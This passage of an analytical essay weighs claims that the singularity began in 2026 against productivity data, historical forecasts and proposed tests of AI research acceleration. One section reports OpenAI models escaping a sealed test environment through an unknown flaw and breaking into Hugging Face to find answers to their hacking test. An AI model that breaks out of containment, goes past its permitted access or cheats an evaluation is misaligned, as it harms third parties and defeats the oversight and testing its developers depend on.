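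Output per hour is a better indicator of that. US nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the latest official figure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% and output at 3.7%, while hours worked rose 0.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates swing widely, so the figure for the whole year is more informative.

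Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. At the faster rate, output per hour would double in 32 years instead of 47. But the improvement began before chatbots came into wide use, so AI cannot explain all of it. Growth over the past year was 2.1%, no faster than the average since 2019. Labour's share of output has fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Anthropic's scenarios also show a falling share, but this series covers only part of the economy, and the share had been falling long before AI.

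Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, also finds no AI boom in the productivity data yet. A boom may have begun without showing up in the data. Fortune (2026) describes a Federal Reserve survey of about 750 executives, who reported larger gains from AI than researchers could find in measures such as company revenue. The survey team attributed the gap to a delay before higher productivity leads to higher output. Separately, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared the present with the mid-1990s, when the internet boom was not yet visible in the data. The executives may also be overestimating the gains, as engineers at Anthropic seem to do.

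The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that the statistics can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count huge capital outlays, and understate its wider benefits. For example, companies often record the cost of training a model as an ordinary expense rather than an investment, so the model isn't counted as an asset even though they will use it for years. Such errors could hide a few tenths of a percentage point of growth, but they are very unlikely to hide ten points.

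According to e15, the American workforce grew by 0.7% a year between 2008 and 2025 but has now almost stopped growing, partly because of immigration policy. Economic growth will therefore depend even more on productivity. The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* reports Musk's guess in September that AI would roughly double American growth to 4% in 2027. If hours worked don't grow, productivity would have to rise almost twice as fast as it did over the past year for Musk to be right, and five to seven times as fast for growth to reach Amodei's 10–15%.

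## Claims in 2026 that the singularity has begun

Several people who run AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close, but nothing in that year's productivity figures looks like one. Most never defined the word, so we have to infer what they meant from the rest of what they said. Their critics made more specific claims about what AI could not yet do, and some of those were out of date by December.

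### What the speakers meant

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The essay mixes three senses of "singularity". The first is the point where prediction fails, which writers on the singularity call an event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing returns. The second is Good's intelligence explosion. Altman called the use of existing AI to help build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though AI does not yet rewrite its own code unaided. The third is exponential progress, which Altman described as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

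That accurately describes an exponential, but it undermines his announcement. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold over any ten-year period, so no point on the curve is special enough to mark the start of the singularity. The smooth curve is also hard to reconcile with the event horizon, because anyone can extend a smooth curve past any date. Marcus was right on this point when he called the essay self-contradictory.

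Altman went further on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026, saying that we are now in the singularity and adding, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). But in the same conversation he said that AI had followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. ABC News took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, but he did not say so in the remarks it quoted. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* notes his earlier prediction that AI would surpass people in most fields by 2030, so he probably didn't mean that it already had. He seems to have meant that change is accelerating, and in that sense the singularity has been under way for centuries.

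Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" in July, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI, and had said much the same in January. He did not explain which sense of the term he meant. Marcus traces similar remarks by Musk back to 2017, a year before OpenAI released its first GPT model, so the latest ones are little evidence that the singularity began in 2026.

Demis Hassabis made a more careful claim in May, when he closed the main presentation at Google's annual developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, and even Marcus thought "foothills" was safer than the other claims. In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in", and pointed to AI agents, coding, and faster progress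 in parts of science and mathematics. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis* reports that he expects gradual improvement rather than the arrival of superintelligence on a single day, but thinks nobody can predict what the world will be like after human-level AI. He therefore expects gradual change now and Vinge's horizon later.

Hassabis also proposed a test for human-level AI. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1901 and see whether it could arrive at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The test would be hard to run properly, because far less text survives from before 1901 than developers use to train a leading model.

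### The Hugging Face break-in

Altman's podcast came out four days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had escaped from a sealed test environment. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* describes how they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the hacking test they were taking.

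Marcus replied that a person at OpenAI had started the test and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney blamed poor security at OpenAI. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that they also warned of "anthropomorphic seduction", the tendency to imagine that AI systems have minds because they talk like us. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity AI would also set its own goals and sustain itself. In this case the models were pursuing a goal that people had set, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

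The critics were right that this was not a singularity, since the models did not improve themselves, but the break-in was not trivial. Although OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, which helps explain why they hacked, it had not asked them to attack another company. Marcus also argued that people can still switch AI off. That was true of two models in a test, but it would be less reassuring if a model had escaped unnoticed.

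### Which objections still held in December

Marcus based part of his case on ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, gives three examples: writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. In July, Marcus counted at most two tasks that AI could do. One task is to translate mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check. The formal versions of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the classification of finite simple groups are strong evidence that AI can now do this. Another is to make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a candidate. AI has produced nothing comparable in screenwriting.

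However, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on only one ability, designing machines, so AI would not need to do all ten. A system with no sense of humour could still be the best AI researcher in the world.

The same reply applies to Riemer and Peter, who argue that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks, they say, and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Its abilities were still very uneven in November, when it excelled at formal mathematics but not at Epoch AI's everyday research tasks. Riemer and Peter conclude that asking whether people or AI are more intelligent "does not compute". That may be so for intelligence as a whole, but we can still ask whether people or AI are better at AI research.

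The objections based on everyday life have held up best. Marcus pointed to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people, and noted that the age of abundance Musk had promised had not come. The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, accepted in July that human-level AI had arrived, but observed that people still commuted, sat at computers and collected their pay much as before. The productivity figures published since then are consistent with his observation. These are good reasons to deny that civilisation as a whole has sped up, but they are not evidence against the acceleration in mathematics.

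The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made many technologists take the risks of AI seriously, gave a more favourable assessment. The Week reports that he told Business Insider AI was showing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. That now looks too cautious, at least for Anthropic. Noahpinion quotes METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the company's acceleration. If so, progress there is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without the self-improvement loop. In the simple model used earlier, that corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.42, below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself.

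Bostrom also said that current AI cannot keep learning from experience. He compared it to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This is probably still true. Models can reread notes from earlier sessions, but that is not the same as acquiring a skill. The limitation matters less for a problem that AI can finish in one sustained effort, as the Navier–Stokes proof showed. Developers can also train the next model on what the last one got wrong, so AI can improve between generations even if no single model learns on the job.

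Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a person can cross the event horizon without noticing anything unusual. If he is right, ordinary life in 2026 is not evidence for or against Altman's claim. An astronaut could still calculate the horizon's location from the black hole's mass. The nearest equivalent for AI is to measure whether the loop sustains itself, and the available estimates suggest that it does not.

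Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. Yet on 6 September he declared that OpenAI's Astra model had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. It was his third such declaration, by Roytburg's count. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he did not mention that standard in September, and no AI was known to have met it. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reported that later in September he called predictions of human extinction irresponsible and unscientific. Joshua Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026) reported that he put the chance of such a disaster at 0%.

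Nobody has the evidence to justify a probability of exactly zero for something so new. Both of Huang's statements suit Nvidia, though they may seem to conflict. The company gains when customers think AI is extremely capable and when governments see no reason to limit it.

### Money, staff and inevitability

Talk of the singularity may attract money whether or not it is true. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman made his July statement, and Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of his pronouncements seem more like "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. A company that spends far more than it earns needs investors who expect much higher profits later, and a claim that history's greatest change has begun gives them a reason to expect those profits.

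Evidence that such declarations move markets is weaker. On the first trading day after Huang's September announcement, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, while Nvidia's fell 2%. But OpenAI had just released a new model, which is a simpler explanation for CoreWeave's rise.

Judging by the bond market, investors don't seem to expect a singularity soon. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that faster growth should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so an economy about to grow by 10% a year should have real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but they remain far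 below that level. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. Investors may be wrong, but they seem to expect much less from AI than the executives predict.

The same talk can help recruit staff. Altman said on the podcast that his work was the most interesting and important thing he could imagine doing, and researchers who agree may accept less money to join him. When OpenAI began, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba turned down offers from other companies, which he estimated at two or three times his market value.

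More subtly, such claims make one future seem inevitable. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish "strong transformationalists", who think AI is certain to transform society, from "weak" ones, who think it likely. They find an early version of the strong view in Vinge's argument that nobody could stop the singularity, because each advance gives its owner an advantage over rivals. Anyone who believes this has a reason to try to be first, which adds to the competition that supposedly makes the outcome certain.

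Suppose ten companies are trying to build superhuman AI, and each has an independent 30% chance of succeeding by some date. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. If one company withdraws, the chance falls only to 96%, so each company may be right that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing. But if all ten stopped, the chance would be zero, so the group as a whole still has a choice.

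Fisher and Severini suspect that this sense of inevitability influences even cautious forecasts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. About two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences organised by the people running the surveys, so believers may have been overrepresented. Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate depends mainly on views of history that nobody can prove scientifically. That description was fairer in January 2025 than it is now. For instance, they cited Daron Acemoglu's argument that a model trained on what people do is unlikely to do better than people. AI has since disproved this in mathematics, where a computer can check its answers.

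Singularity talk can also draw attention away from decisions that people face now. Altman wrote in his 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" we could in theory have anything else, which puts one of the hardest conditions in brackets. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get rich so quickly that we could consider policies we never could before. Workers who lose their jobs first will need those policies earlier. The essay's title is itself reassuring, and Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* reads the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that the essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine, when he thinks that by default it won't be.

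Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a more political criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Their acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and a modern cosmism named after the tradition that Fedorov began. They argue that these movements drive the pursuit of AGI and carry on ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, such as ranking people by intelligence and trying to create superior humans. Separately, they argue that a system meant to do everything is hard to test for safety because it has no clear specification to test it against. They would rather see people build systems for defined purposes, which engineers can test.

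The practical point is stronger. The movements they group together disagree sharply, and some of their members campaign to stop AGI rather than build it. An idea's history also does not determine whether it is true, and neither does its resemblance to religion.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation" among Silicon Valley's billionaires. In his account, it reduces social problems to technical ones, presents the growth of their companies as a moral duty, and promises an escape from every limit, including death. This explains well why an executive might find the singularity attractive, but Becker's case that it will not happen has to rest on science. His scientific case was stronger against colonies on Mars than against AI, which has changed quickly since he wrote.

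### Are the speakers sincere?

An executive who profits from a forecast may still be right. Altman wrote in 2025 that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and AI results in mathematics that year bore him out. He also wrote that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, which The Indian Express misreported as a prediction that they will be commonplace. He did not adopt his beliefs to sell ChatGPT, since he wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

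Some of the same companies have also asked for limits on their own work. Dario Amodei told ABC News in June that the government should be able to block the release of unsafe AI "in a narrow way". In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Altman said in July that trading liberty for safety always brought a long-term loss, but CBS News reports that by September he too had called for a slowdown. In November OpenAI proposed thresholds based on how well its models predict text.

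Huang attributed such calls to "ulterior reasons". Fisher and Severini quote a similar charge made in 2023 by the investor Marc Andreessen, that some executives want regulation because it would protect them from new competitors. This motive is plausible for an expensive licence, which a large company can afford and a start-up may not be able to. It is less plausible for a ceiling on how capable any model may be, because the leading companies would reach the ceiling first and have to wait while their rivals caught up. OpenAI's thresholds are closer to a ceiling, so they are better evidence of sincerity than a request for licensing would be.

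Actions that cost money are even better evidence. In April Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model, warning that people could use it to get past cybersecurity protections across the internet. By June it had made an equally powerful model available to some customers. The company therefore gave up some sales for about two months, a real but not enormous sacrifice. The public warning may also have helped to advertise the model. Overall, the evidence suggests that many of these executives believe most of what they say about AI's power, though they could still be wrong about the singularity.

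### Noah Smith's objection to the debate

In November 2026 Smith argued that people were spending too much effort on whether there will be an intelligence explosion. He observed that AI has progressed quickly in mathematics since 2023, yet nobody counts that progress as an explosion. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even at the present pace. If he is right, governments need to prepare for very powerful AI whether or not it designs its own successors.

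Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth economic growth. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machinery in which a technology had little effect until it was good enough to be worth adopting. Productivity where it was adopted then rose quickly before levelling off. He calls these episodes "little local Singularities". Mathematics may be going through one now, and other fields could follow at different times, so economy-wide averages would hide many of the changes people experience.

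His argument about policy is weaker. He writes that an explosion will happen if it is possible, and that halving the pace of progress might only delay it from 2032 to 2037. He thinks governments could slow AI down but not stop it, and he quotes Vinge in support. This is the reasoning that Fisher and Severini describe, in which people who believe nobody can prevent something take that as a reason not to try. Five extra years would also allow a lot of time for safety research or new laws, given how much AI changed between 2023 and 2026.

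Whether a slowdown can work depends partly on the question Smith wants to set aside. While the self-improvement loop's strength is below 1, halving the contributions of people and new chips would eventually halve the rate of progress. Once the strength reaches 1, AI could keep up the pace without them, and a limit on new chips might come too late.

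## What the cases share and what evidence would settle the question

Nobody can tell from an announcement whether AI's self-improvement loop is close to sustaining itself. Older forecasts are a better guide to what evidence would settle this, because we now know what went wrong with several of them.

| Case | Quantity measured | Curve or mechanism | Date given | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
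| Condorcet (1795) | Length of life, equality | Growing knowledge, better education | None | Lives more than twice as long, but wars continued |
| Fedorov, Teilhard | None | A common effort to raise the dead; minds drawing together | None | Nothing to check |
| Industrial Revolution | Output per person | Better machines, larger rewards for inventors | Nobody foretold it | British growth rose from almost nothing to about 1% a year |
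| Adams (1909) | Length of historical phases | Each phase lasts the square root of the one before | 1921, or about 2025 | Wrong |
| Von Foerster (1960) | World population | Hyperbola | 13 November 2026 | Close for thirty years, then far too high |
| Good (1965) | Machine intelligence, with no unit | Machines design better machines | Probably by 2000 | Late, but AI now speeds up AI research |
| Vinge (1993) | None | Good's loop, on faster hardware | 2005–2030 | Four years left |
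| Hanson (2000) | World output | Jumps to ever faster exponential growth | 2067–2120 in some versions | Open; growth since then below his curve |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Computing power per dollar | A growth rate that itself grows | 2029 and 2045 | Growth still exponential but no longer accelerating; both dates open |
| Roodman (2020) | World output | Hyperbola with random shocks | Median 2047 | Open; recent growth below the curve |
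| *AI 2027* (2025) | Speed of AI research | Automated researchers | End of 2027 | Near schedule on tests, behind on ordinary research tasks |
| Double-digit growth | National output | AI workers and AI research | Mostly the 2030s | US output per hour up 2.1% in a year |
| Mathematics (2026) | Open problems solved | Many AI agents, automatic proof checking | No standard forecast | Five major results in 87 days |
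| Executives (2026) | Usually none | Usually unstated | Already begun | No agreed meaning to check |

Most of the forecasters could choose what to measure, and different choices would have given different dates. Adams could have counted in months, and Kurzweil could have picked different milestones. Von Foerster's group had less freedom because they relied on other people's population estimates, so their failure is unusually clear.

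Forecasters also tended to extend a curve far beyond their data. Von Foerster's figures stopped in 1958, 68 years before the date he predicted, and included almost none of the fall in births. Most of the other predicted dates were within about forty years of the forecast, when many readers could expect to be alive. Wishful thinking may explain some of this, but we also remember the near dates because few people would read a forecast for the year 2400.

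Fisher and Severini trace disagreements about AI's future to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what period to judge a prediction, and what path technology follows in the long run. The first question now matters less, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be valid whether or not its author had a mind. The other two concern the timing of predictions and the shape of technological growth, which people can test.

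The case for AI also rests on better evidence than its predecessors had. Good reasoned about a machine that nobody had built, whereas METR has studied a company where AI already speeds up the development of AI. Outsiders do some of the measuring. AI has also settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics, with proofs checked by computer. Teilhard had no such results to support his theory. But a working feedback loop does not make a predicted date reliable. The loop between population and technology was probably real too, and it broke when families became smaller.

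### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus tried to work out how an approaching singularity would show up in ordinary economic statistics. He defined a singularity as a sharp and lasting acceleration of economic growth, driven by computing. His paper "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" circulated from 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2021.

He considered two routes. On the demand side, cheaper information goods might take a growing share of spending, as in Quiggin's argument about computing. On the supply side, firms might replace workers with computers and software, which he called information capital. Growth would then speed up, since firms can keep adding capital but not workers.

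Both routes require people or firms to respond strongly to prices. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson describes a typical simulation of the supply side. The workforce is constant, and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. The elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, so when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 1.25% more of it relative to labour. They therefore spend a growing share of their money on capital, and economic growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

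The process is slow at first. Suppose capital receives 40% of all income. With an elasticity of 1.25, doubling the effective amount of capital per worker raises that share to about 43%, and ten doublings raise it to about 73%. With an elasticity of 0.8, the first doubling would lower the share to about 36%, because scarce labour would hold production back.

The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* lists six of Nordhaus's tests.

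| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising by about half a point a year | Passed, but about a century away |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Apart from computers, prices were falling slowly | Failed |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking | Failed |
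| Information makes up most of the capital stock | Its share was rising | Passed, but over a century away |
| Wages grow faster | Their growth was slowing | Failed |

Four of the six therefore pointed against a singularity. The published version has seven tests, five of which failed. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

Newer American figures change one of these results and complicate others. Productivity growth is no longer slowing. It has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous twelve years, but remains below the roughly 2.8% of the postwar boom, which is not considered a singularity. Labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector has fallen to a record low of 53%, which leaves 47% for capital. If capital's share rose by half a percentage point a year, it would take more than a century to reach 100%. The wage evidence looks worse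 for the hypothesis, because a falling labour share means that hourly pay is growing more slowly than output per hour.

One participant in the forum discussion thought Nordhaus had relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology changes an economy. He still accepted the slow productivity growth as evidence against an early singularity, and thought the chance of one by 2100 was probably below 50% on economic grounds alone. He argued that because periods of slow growth tend to last, the recent one should delay Roodman's projected date by at least 20 to 40 years.

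A more serious weakness is that Nordhaus projected the capital and information shares forward at their current pace, which anyone who expects an acceleration would expect to change. His tests are good evidence against a singularity that was already spreading gradually through the whole economy, but they would give little warning of one that began inside a few AI companies. National statistics would be among the last places it appeared, as they were for Britain's Industrial Revolution.

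### Testing AI's capabilities

A fair test of capability requires someone other than the developer to choose the measure, the forecast and the date before the results come in. Epoch AI partly did this in April 2026, when its researchers decided beforehand to judge curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, including one that adjusts for more frequent model releases, which can look like faster progress.

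The same method could test whether the latest speed-up continues. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 20 points in the year to November 2026. A rise of 30 or more in the year to November 2027 would be strong evidence that progress is still accelerating. Another 20 would suggest a faster but steady pace, and a return to the earlier 14 would suggest that the speed-up was temporary. One more year at the same pace would be needed to rule out the possibility that a single unusually good model had skewed the result.

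Even this test could mislead. On the index, Epoch AI scores GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at about 158.6. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The best score rose at about 15 points a year before March 2026 and about 23 a year afterwards, which looks like a clear acceleration. But the margin of error for GPT-5.4 Pro runs from about 156 to 161, and if its true score was 161, the rate was about 19 points a year in both periods.

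Tests that researchers fix in advance can also become too easy. CORE-Bench checks whether an AI model can repeat a published study's analysis using the original code and data. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and solved nearly all of the benchmark fifteen months later. Evaluators therefore need a reserve of much harder tasks, including some of the messy real work that Naam points out is missing from automatically graded tests.

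A definition can cause trouble too. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it was that growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would accelerate threefold over some two-year period before 2029. If effective compute normally grew tenfold a year, a threefold acceleration would mean thousandfold growth each year, or millionfold growth in two years. METR worked with experts on the wording, yet some participants still seemed to interpret it differently. The deadline makes this a useful test, but only if the organisers also agree in advance who will calculate the result and from which data.

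### Discoveries for the same effort

Discoveries can increase because people are searching harder, so a rise does not prove that research has become more productive. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found the sharpest rise in discoveries of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can exploit. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Disclosures for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, rose from six to 39 by early August.

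The practical importance of these finds seems to have risen less. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. One database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited, though they may exploit the rest later. METR suggests that heavy spending could explain much of the rise in finds. Anthropic alone has pledged up to $100 million of access to its Mythos model for finding and fixing flaws.

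A better test would divide discoveries by their total cost, including salaries, experiments and running AI. METR attempts this with its "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement. AI is the better buy only below that budget. In the contest to train a small language model quickly, METR estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300 for the six models it tested.

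If the horizon rose from thousands of dollars to millions within two or three years, AI could take over serious research projects at a lower cost than people. If it stayed in the thousands while benchmark scores rose sharply, the scores would be a poor guide to research ability. The horizon estimate depends on the cost of human work, which METR inferred from two contributors and an AI model's own estimates. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

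Comparing people with and without AI has become difficult. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. For a later trial, METR (2026) had trouble recruiting developers because more of them refused to do any work without AI. The people who benefit most are likely to decline to take part, so the trial probably understates the benefit. A comparison of whole teams or companies might avoid this bias, but early adopters may differ from the rest in other ways.

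Paper counts are not a reliable measure of whether science is accelerating. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per preprint. Papers per author had risen since November 2022, but mostly because teams had grown. If two researchers who used to write one paper each now write two together, each is credited with two papers, though the pair still produces two in total.

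The most informative test would be in a field where no program can check the answers, such as experimental biology. Each year, an independent panel could take a random sample of findings, have other teams try to reproduce them, and divide the number that held up by total spending. If that ratio doubled in five years, it would reverse the usual trend of ideas getting harder to find. If the number of papers multiplied while the ratio stayed flat, AI would be producing more text without adding knowledge. The first useful answer might come around 2031. Panels could still overrate fashionable work, and companies might keep their best discoveries secret.

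Evidence that research has not sped up can go out of date quickly. In August, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running measures of algorithmic progress, including chess software and the exponent of matrix multiplication. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered that exponent by 0.0024 in total. By the end of November, OpenAI's models had lowered it by another 0.12, about fifty times as much.

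### Faster medicine, building and growth

Testing for a civilisational acceleration takes longer, because the gains have to last and reach people who do not work in AI.

| Measure | Evidence for acceleration | Evidence against | Earliest good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output per hour, leaving out the construction of AI data centres | Growth above 3% a year for five years | Growth of 2% or less, although most firms use capable AI | About 2031 |
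| New medicines | One in five drugs that enter human trials reaches patients, up from about one in ten | Still about one in ten, with trials taking as long as before | Mid-2030s |
| Homes and power lines | Half the time from application to completion | Only data centres go up faster | About 2031 |
| Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries | A rise of half a year or more every year for ten years | A rise of a quarter of a year or less | About 2036 |

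The productivity test takes years because small differences in growth add up slowly. After five years, growth of 3% a year puts output per hour only about 4% higher than growth of 2.2% does. A recession can also raise output per hour temporarily if firms dismiss their least productive workers first. The bet between Moll and MacAskill sets a threshold of 15% growth in output per person within a single year, which would avoid these problems but miss any smaller acceleration.

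Faster drug approval could mean that regulators had lowered their standards, so a fair test would also measure how many drugs they later withdraw and how much the new drugs help patients. The share of drugs that pass the middle stage of trials, which first shows whether a drug works, could provide evidence earlier, by about 2030. For construction, ordinary buildings are a better test than data centres, because data centre owners can afford to pay extra for scarce electricians and equipment.

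Life expectancy in the leading countries has risen by about a quarter of a year per year for most of the period since 1840. The threshold in the table is twice that pace but only half the rate Kurzweil expects diligent people to enjoy by 2030. Short periods are misleading here too. American life expectancy rose by about two years between 2021 and 2023, mainly because fewer people died of COVID-19.

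These tests could miss benefits that statistics barely record, such as free medical advice. Their results will also come too late for some decisions. If *AI 2027* is even roughly right, governments will have to act on capability and research data years before life expectancy data could confirm anything.

### Figures that only AI companies have

Some of the most useful evidence exists only inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, including that 26%,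 Claude can at least do large parts of the task under close human direction, but it does none of the work fully autonomously.

The 26% is hard to interpret by itself. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimates imply a larger effect, presumably because Claude also speeds up tasks that people lead.

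The figure would be much more useful alongside an independent record of progress. If AI's share rises to most of the work over the next two years and progress speeds up with it, the loop is probably getting stronger. If its share rises but progress does not speed up, research is probably being held back by tasks that AI cannot do well or by a shortage of chips for experiments. If progress speeds up while AI's share stays flat, the cause is more likely to be people or new chips. The main problem is that Anthropic classifies the tasks itself, and its staff may shift towards the kinds of work that Claude does well.

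The public cannot yet make such a comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, which at least lets readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it would narrow the dispute but not end it.

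Public figures can also lag behind what a company knows. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that the company's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

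Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help rivals go faster. That concern is reasonable, though it also suits the company commercially. Outside evaluators who work inside several companies could check the details and publish only the totals. Anthropic plans to host such evaluators from more than one organisation, which would make one group's mistakes easier to catch.

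Companies would also have to agree on comparable measures. Pretraining loss depends on how each company splits text into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which measures how much information a model needs to reconstruct a fixed amount of text, however the company splits it. The companies would still need to run their models on the same text and keep it out of their training data.

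Even then, a single measure would be easy to exploit. Kaplan warned, IT之家 reports, that if limits were based on loss, developers would have a reason to manipulate it or to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limits would not cover. He would combine several measures, including tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

### Claims that no evidence could refute

These tests could not disprove some claims about the singularity. An executive who says it has begun, without defining it, can point to whatever improved that year. Someone who blames slow growth on delayed adoption, without saying how long the delay should last, can do so indefinitely. In 1983, according to Fisher and Severini, Vinge wrote that the process leading to the singularity "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". If any process could lead to the singularity, the failure of one is not evidence against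 the forecast.

A prediction with a precise number can still be hard to test if its outcome is vague. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki predicts further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. At the pace METR measured in 2026, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. But Pachocki admits he does not know what the capabilities will be, so almost any impressive result could count as a success. He could fix this by asking outsiders to choose test tasks before the next model is ready.

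The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki made a riskier forecast. According to METR, he predicted in August 2026 that the year would end with at least a million proven conjectures and solved problems, and answers to about 99% of mathematicians' current questions. He will almost certainly be wrong, since OpenAI's large October release addressed a few hundred open problems and four of the seven Millennium Prize problems remain unsolved. His forecast is still more useful than a vague one, because we can learn something about the speed of progress from its failure.

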